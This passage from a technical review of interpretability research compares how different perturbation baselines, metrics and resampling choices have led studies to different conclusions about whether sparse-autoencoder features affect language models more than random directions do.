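The standard remedy is to resample whole texts. The experimenter draws 16,000 texts at random from the original 16,000, with repeats allowed, keeps all the tokens of each chosen text, and recalculates the result. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of results that reflects the variation between texts. For a simple mean, the experimenter can get nearly the same estimate of uncertainty by averaging within each text and taking the standard error of those averages. If several sequences come from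 one long document, the experimenter should resample documents instead.

Comparisons between directions are more precise when the difference is calculated within each context before averaging. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim noticed that the scale of the L2 response varied a lot between contexts, but that all directions tested in a given context shared most of this variation. They therefore left error bands off one plot and gave within-context comparisons instead. At every angle, their two example feature directions had a larger effect than random directions in at least 63% of the 30 contexts. At the least favourable angle, that is 19 contexts, which is weak evidence on its own because 30 coin tosses would give 19 or more heads about one time in ten. They also report that the median difference was significantly positive.

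Features need the same treatment as texts. Lindsey averaged over contexts, tokens and features, and the error bars in Anthropic's write-up show the standard error over features. They indicate how much the result might change with another sample of features from the same SAE, but not with a newly trained SAE or another model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted their exponent to 318 pairs of matched-sentence directions, but those pairs came from only 33 directions. Each direction appears in about 19 pairs on average, so one unusual direction affects many of the fitted values. They resampled directions instead of pairs, which gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

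A claim about features in general requires resampling both texts and features, because a result can be stable across one but depend on an unusual sample of the other. The experimenter can resample both together in each repetition. If the interval is still too wide, comparing its width when resampling only texts with its width when resampling only features shows which to collect more of.

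## How measurement choices have changed the verdict on sparse-autoencoder features

Some researchers have concluded from perturbation tests that SAE features affect a model much more than random directions do, and others that the effects of the two are hard to tell apart. Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers compared the features with different baselines.

The table lists the choices behind each verdict and includes two forum studies not yet discussed. One compares SAE features with contrastive directions, which run from the average activation for one kind of text to the average for another. The other compares several metrics by how well they separate SAE features from random directions.

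| Study | Model and layer pushed | Step unit | Metric and read-off point | Averaging | Compared with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Four-layer transformer, after the third layer | Multiple of the feature's activity | Loss at the output | Mean over active tokens and features | Random steps of equal length | Features matter more than chance |
| Gurnee | GPT-2 small, each layer in turn | Length of the SAE's error | KL at the output | Mean over 2 million tokens | Isotropic directions | SAE errors do abnormal damage |
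| Lee and Heimersheim, SAE errors | GPT-2 small, several layers | Length of the SAE's error | KL at the output | Mean over tokens | Covariance-matched directions | Errors look ordinary at layer 6, with variation elsewhere |
| Lee and Heimersheim, SAE features | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Distance | KL at the output | Mean over 2 million tokens | Isotropic and covariance-matched directions | Stronger than isotropic, mixed against covariance-matched |
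| Giglemiani and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 1 | Distance and fraction of the path | L2 after the last layer | Distribution over 1,000 pushes | Random points with real mean and covariance | Targets built from SAE features have more effect than random points |
| Contrastive-direction study | Gemma 2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, layer 2; Qwen 3-1.7B, layer 7 | Angle | L2 at the second-to-last layer | Median, with single curves | Contrastive directions and differences of real activations | SAE features mostly act like random directions |
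| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Gemma-2-9B, layer 2 | Angle, rescaled by each direction's own threshold | L2 at the second-to-last layer | Median over 30 prompts | Mixtures of two features | The model slightly favours pure features |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 19; Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | Activities copied from another token | Facts in the model's answers | Mean over three training runs | SAEs with random parts | Editing scores do not certify features |
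| Learning-coefficient study | GPT-2 small, layer 9 | Ablation to the mean | KL at the output | Each direction's 16 strongest activations | Random directions | Features separate almost completely |

### Subtracting the base activation

In Heimersheim's 2024 experiments, every perturbation moved the base activation x towards a target T. Lee and Heimersheim consider this a flawed baseline. Moving a fraction t of the way multiplies x by 1 − t, which weakens all the active features while adding new content. A perturbation along an inactive SAE feature only adds content, so comparing the two mixes the effect of direction with the effect of partially ablating the whole activation.

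The subtraction also turns the activation further. With the norm of 56 and typical distance of 40 given earlier for layer 1, a step of 40 towards a real target turns the activation by 42°, while a perpendicular step of the same length turns it by 36°. The gap widens for steps that go past the target.

To separate the two effects, they compared four directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

- from the base activation to another real activation;
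- from the base activation to a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations;
- the difference between two real activations, neither of them the base;
- the difference between two such random vectors, which is the covariance-matched direction used throughout this discussion.

The two directions that subtract the base activation produced a higher KL divergence on average than the two that don't. Among those that subtract it, real targets had a stronger effect than random ones, as Heimersheim had found. But the difference between two real activations had almost the same effect as the difference between two random vectors. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting the base activation had probably influenced the earlier result.

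That explanation seems right but incomplete. Real and random targets both involve subtracting the base activation, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why real targets have more effect. What replaces the base activation's content must also matter. A push towards a real target ends at an activation that the model would produce for some other text, whereas adding the difference of two real activations to a third need not produce such an activation.

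The new baseline is also an imperfect stand-in for features. If activations are sums of features, the difference x₁ − x₂ is too, but features active only in x₂ have negative activity in it. Lee and Heimersheim expect negative features to be less meaningful. The similar results for real and random differences are therefore good evidence that covariance matching makes a reasonable baseline, but they only weakly support the claim that the model responds to true features as it does to noise.

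### SAE errors against the new baseline

Using the same SAEs, metric and step length, Lee and Heimersheim then confirmed Gurnee's finding that SAE reconstructions damage predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same length. When they replaced the isotropic noise with covariance-matched noise, the average KL was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with different L0s had nearly the same KL as this noise.

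Changing the comparison direction alone changed the verdict, since the reconstructions did exactly as much damage as before. An SAE error that looks ordinary beside covariance-matched noise can still be a serious loss of fidelity, so a user who wants to know how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions should look at the KL divergence itself.

The result also varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes the follow-up work as finding that the effect "disappears" with the new baseline, which is a fair summary of layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

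The match is also between averages. Gurnee found that some reconstructions behaved like isotropic noise while others did far more damage. If the same is true against covariance-matched noise, an SAE could have an ordinary average error and still do abnormal damage on particular tokens. Repeating his test with many covariance-matched random draws per token would settle this.

There is a case for a baseline that also removes some of the original activation's content. Lee and Heimersheim chose directions without a −x term partly because SAE errors need not involve the original activation x. But when an SAE misses something in x, replacing x with the reconstruction removes it, which is a kind of ablation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* found that in Gemma 2 models, a linear function of the activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. It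 also ruled out feature shrinkage by the SAEs as the main explanation. The errors in these models therefore depend heavily on x. Such a baseline would probably produce more KL than covariance-matched noise, which would make SAE errors look more ordinary still.

### SAE features against the new baseline

Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along the decoder direction of a randomly chosen feature that was inactive in the text. For every SAE they tested, these directions had a greater average effect than isotropic directions. Whether they also had a greater effect than covariance-matched directions depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

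An experimenter with only the isotropic baseline would have concluded that SAEs find directions the model uses. With the covariance-matched baseline, the same KL curves support the weaker claim that only some SAEs find directions with more effect than typical variation in the activations.

In all three types of SAE, features from SAEs with lower L0 had larger effects. Sparser SAEs may find more important features. Alternatively, an SAE allowed only a few active features per token must explain more of the activation's variance with each one, which would pull its feature directions towards those in which activations vary most. The covariance-matched baseline shows that such directions have larger effects even when they aren't SAE features. Comparing each feature with random directions that have the same activation variance would help distinguish these explanations.

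Lee and Heimersheim compared three SAEs with L0s of about 30 and found that features from the basic end-to-end SAE affected the model's output least. Features from the end-to-end variant that also matches later layers had less effect than ordinary SAE features for small perturbations, though the gap shrank as the perturbations grew. This was the most surprising result, because end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output, so their features might be expected to affect it more.

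They suspect that the basic end-to-end features are closer to isotropic, which would fit the variance explanation. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

End-to-end training optimizes the effect of the whole reconstruction, with each feature at its usual activity. It does not require a feature to have a large effect per unit of distance when an experimenter inserts it into unrelated text, so this result does not show that the training fails.

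### Contrastive directions in larger models

Lee and Heimersheim had no positive control, meaning directions they could be fairly confident were real features. Without one, it is hard to tell whether SAE features performed poorly or the test could not detect features at all. The contrastive-direction study, which Ferreira da Silva co-authored and which appeared between October 2025 and July 2026, provides such a control.

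The researchers built each contrastive direction from thirty matched pairs of prompts, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and Mandarin. They subtracted the average activation for one language from the average for the other, and did the same for Python and Haskell code and for male and female wording. Then they rotated the last-token activations of ten held-out prompts from one class towards the other class, keeping the norm constant.

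For comparison, they rotated the same activations along the ten SAE features most active on each prompt. Their random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, which are the stronger kind of baseline.

Contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. SAE features behaved like random directions in most cases. Features chosen at random from the whole SAE gave similar results, as did features that respond strongly to the opposite class, such as Mandarin features added to an English prompt.

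The researchers changed several choices to see whether the result would survive:

- They added the direction in steps of equal length instead of rotating, so the norm could change.
- They replaced late-layer L2 distance with KL divergence at the output.
- They measured cosine distance at the same late layer.
- They pushed at layer 8 instead of layer 2, which gave weaker plateaus.

Contrastive directions still had the stronger effect in each check, though the researchers ran these checks on the English-to-Mandarin direction in Gemma. The response also corresponded to visible behaviour. Ferreira da Silva reported that in Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% at a rotation of about 20°, close to the peak of the response curve.

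These checks rule out the metric and the change in norm as explanations, but they do not address another advantage of the contrastive directions. A push from English towards Mandarin subtracts the average English activation from the activation of an English prompt. This removes some of what the base activation contains, much as the flawed 2024 baseline did, though only the part that distinguishes the two languages. SAE features and differences between unrelated texts do not systematically do this.

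One could test for this by pushing Mandarin prompts further in the Mandarin direction, or by starting from text unrelated to the contrast. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later did something close to the second. They started from ordinary web text and found that their two example contrastive directions still had a larger effect than isotropic directions in most contexts. The subtraction therefore cannot explain the whole advantage. But isotropic directions are the weaker baseline, so this result does not show how much of the advantage would remain against the stronger one.

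The breadth of the concept may also matter. Changing the language affects almost every later word, so a perturbation along a language direction should greatly change the activations in a late layer. A feature for a narrow topic might be just as real but change them much less. Gender is a narrower contrast than language but also gave a strong response, which is evidence that breadth isn't the full explanation.

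### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find that SAE features have no consistent advantage over random directions that vary as real activations do. The contrastive study used differences between real activations as its baseline, and Lee and Heimersheim found that these have nearly the same effect as covariance-matched directions. The baselines are therefore similar, so the two results support each other even though the studies used different models, layers and metrics.

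They disagree about how often SAE features beat the baseline. For Lee and Heimersheim it depended on the SAE, while the contrastive study found little difference in most cases. Several choices could account for that:

- Lee and Heimersheim averaged KL over tokens and features, so a minority of very sensitive features could raise the whole curve. The contrastive study emphasised the median, which would hide them.
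- They pushed every token in a text, which lets effects build up through attention. The contrastive study pushed only the last token.
- They found that L0 matters. An SAE with a high L0 could give the weaker result with no change in the model or method.
- The contrastive study's main SAE test increased features that were already active, and Lindsey found that doubling a feature did much less than ablating it. The similar results for other features make this a less likely explanation.

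The contrastive study concluded that the model does not treat SAE directions specially, and described this result as confirming both Lee and Heimersheim and Giglemiani and colleagues. The second claim is weakly supported, because Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that SAE features contain more information about the model's computation than random directions do. They had pushed towards whole activations assembled from many SAE features, which tests the combination as well as the individual features. SAE features could help to describe a realistic activation even if a push along any one of them had no special effect.

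### A different verdict at the same layer

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested SAE features at the same layer of the same Gemma model, with the same late-layer distance, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their mixture test, SAE features had an average exponent p of 2.28. A p above 2 means that a mixture of two directions needs a larger perturbation than either direction alone. In the forum version of the paper, they interpret this result as evidence that SAE features approximate directions that the network treats preferentially.

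Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. The contrastive study compared the angles at which different directions leave the plateau. The mixture test divides each direction's push by the push that direction needs on its own, to remove differences in sensitivity. Two SAE features could each need as large a rotation as a random direction and still give a p of 2.3, if a mixture of them needed a slightly larger rotation.

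Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found it difficult to use one threshold for all directions, because the least responsive never reached it and the most responsive crossed it at very small angles. They instead set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. Both directions then cross the threshold, but the test does not measure which pair is more sensitive overall.

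Results for two other sets of directions show that p does not measure sensitivity or variance. MELBO directions are found by searching for perturbations that change a late layer as much as possible, so the model is extremely sensitive to them by design, yet their average p was only 2.21 (confidence interval 2.01 to 2.42). The directions along which activations vary most had a p of 2.03, close to that of isotropic directions. High variance might explain why some SAE features have large effects in Lee and Heimersheim's test, but it does not seem to explain the features' exponent here.

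The two studies also chose features differently. The contrastive study used the features most active on a particular prompt and some random ones. The mixture test used the 33 features most active across 10,000 web texts. Running both tests on the same features would show whether this difference matters.

The exponent for contrastive directions is better supported than the one for SAE features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, metric, threshold, text and type of perturbation, and the average exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. They report no such tests for SAE features.

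The test itself may also be unreliable. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to directions from J-lens, a method from an Anthropic paper on a "workspace" inside language models that assigns a direction to each vocabulary token. They tested 100 pairs of Chinese words at layer 36 of the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B and found no sign that these directions are privileged over their mixtures in the model. Since J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both J-lens and the test. This seems sensible, because if J-lens directions are features, then a direction can be a feature despite having a low exponent.

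### Editing facts with random SAEs

Researchers can also test SAE features for causal effects by checking whether they allow precise edits. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether an edit changes one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. The researcher runs the SAE on a token such as "Paris", uses a trained mask to select some of the features, replaces their activations with those for "Tokyo", and lets the model continue. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

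The study compared ordinary SAEs with versions with random parts. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that help determine when each feature is active. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, for two SAE designs with an L0 of 160. The random directions are isotropic.

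| Version | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.739 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.623 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.562 | 0.591 |

The main result, that random baselines match trained SAEs, depends on the soft-frozen version, whose directions are only partly random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction could therefore be nearly 30 times as well aligned with a true feature as a random one, and a push of length 10 along it would move the activation by 6 along that feature.

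*Sanity Checks* correctly argues that a soft-frozen decoder has practically no chance of containing any given feature exactly, but an edit may not need the exact feature. When the study tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the BatchTopK score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. Even at 0.95, a decoder direction can have a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

The frozen decoder is the stricter random baseline, and its scores are clearly lower, but the benchmark's scale makes them look better than they are. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for changing the target and up to 1 for preserving the rest, for an average of about 0.5. The trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.22 above that level, and the frozen decoder only 0.06. As with loss recovered, the choice of zero point makes a large difference look small.

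At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The edits may have barely worked there for any SAE, trained or random, so the near-tie is weak evidence about features.

The study trained each version three times. Across all layers, models and types of baseline, trained SAEs did significantly better on editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. But with only three runs, and a large spread between them at layer 12, the comparison with soft-frozen BatchTopK decoders could easily fail to detect a difference of 0.07.

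The researchers explicitly present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. The results support that reading. A good editing score does not show that individual features are right, especially because the mask can combine many of them, but the scores do show that learning the directions helps, at least at layer 12.

### Which metric separates features best?

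The learning-coefficient study used 500 SAE features and 500 random directions at layer 9 of GPT-2 small to test which metric best distinguished the features from the random directions.

Their own metric uses the local learning coefficient, which estimates how tightly a task constrains a network's weights. Near a point of minimum loss, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. A larger λ means that fewer changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

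The study applied this to individual directions in two ways. The functional version measures how tightly the earlier weights are constrained by keeping the feature's activity the same. The behavioural version changes the weights, records the feature's new activity, inserts that activity into the original model and measures the KL divergence at the output, so this version also depends on the later layers.

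For each metric, the authors found the single cutoff that best separated features from random directions. With equal numbers of each, the error rate is

δ = ½(1 − KS)

where KS is the same statistic that Giglemiani and colleagues used.

| Metric | Error rate | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional learning coefficient | 0.4% | 0.99 |
| KL after ablation to the mean, 16 strongest activations | 1% | 0.98 |
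| Concentration of the effect after ablation to zero, 8 strongest activations | 4.6% | 0.91 |
| Behavioural learning coefficient | 8.5% | 0.83 |

The two best metrics misclassified 4 and 10 of the 1,000 directions, which the paper rightly treats as comparable given the sample size. Ordinary ablation is much simpler to run, and the learning-coefficient estimates needed settings chosen partly by looking for well-behaved graphs.

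Summarising the ablation results over only the strongest activations separated features from random directions much better than averaging over all the text. Setting the activation to its mean worked better than setting it to zero when the metric was KL divergence, but zero worked slightly better when the metric was how concentrated the effect was.

An error rate of 1% seems to contradict the finding that SAE features behave like random directions. Two measurement choices probably explain much of the discrepancy. One is the use of ordinary random directions as the baseline. Heimersheim criticised this baseline in the comments as weak because activations vary so unevenly, and he supported another commenter's suggestion to use combinations of SAE features instead.

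The ablations also had unequal lengths. An SAE feature is usually inactive but sometimes very active, so its strongest activations are unusually large. Activity along a random direction mixes many features, so it should have fewer extreme values. Removing the 16 strongest activations would then take a longer step for SAE features than for random directions, and produce a larger KL divergence even if the model were equally sensitive to both. The experiment shows that features and random directions differ when each is at its strongest, which helps in recognising an SAE feature, but it does not show that the model is more sensitive to the feature's direction.

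The functional coefficient avoids this problem because it measures how the model computes a feature's activity, not what the activity does afterwards. Even so, its correlation with the ablation effect was 0.47 among SAE features. One suggested explanation is that better approximations of true features may score higher on both measures. Another is that the model may devote more of its weights to features with larger effects.

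### Does a weak response make a feature unreal?

The contrastive study gives the strongest argument against SAE features, because its test easily detects some meaningful directions and SAE features mostly fail it. The study presents this as evidence that SAEs do not find the features the model computes with, but a weak response to one direction has other possible causes.

A feature may record something that the model needs only at a later token, or only in combination with other features. In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a note titled *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. If features differ in their connections to later layers, some will have little effect when perturbed, even though they accurately describe the activation.

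An SAE may also have split one broad concept into many features. Suppose the Mandarin direction is an equal sum of 25 SAE features at right angles to each other. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it, so a push of length 10 along one feature moves the activation by only 2 along the Mandarin direction. Each feature could therefore respond to a real aspect of Mandarin text and still look like a random direction in the contrastive test.

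If, as this defence holds, the model responds to the sum of SAE features but hardly at all to each feature alone, the sum is a better candidate for the unit that the model computes with. The SAE features would then label parts of the text accurately but be of little use in explaining the computation.

The mixture test could distinguish these possibilities. If two features are fragments of one direction that the model reads, their pushes add up, so a mixture should need a shorter push than either feature alone, giving an exponent below 2. If they are separate units, the exponent should be above 2. The average of 2.28 for the most active features in Gemma suggests that those features are not mainly fragments of one another, but we can't infer from it whether the same is true of the Mandarin features that responded weakly in the contrastive study.
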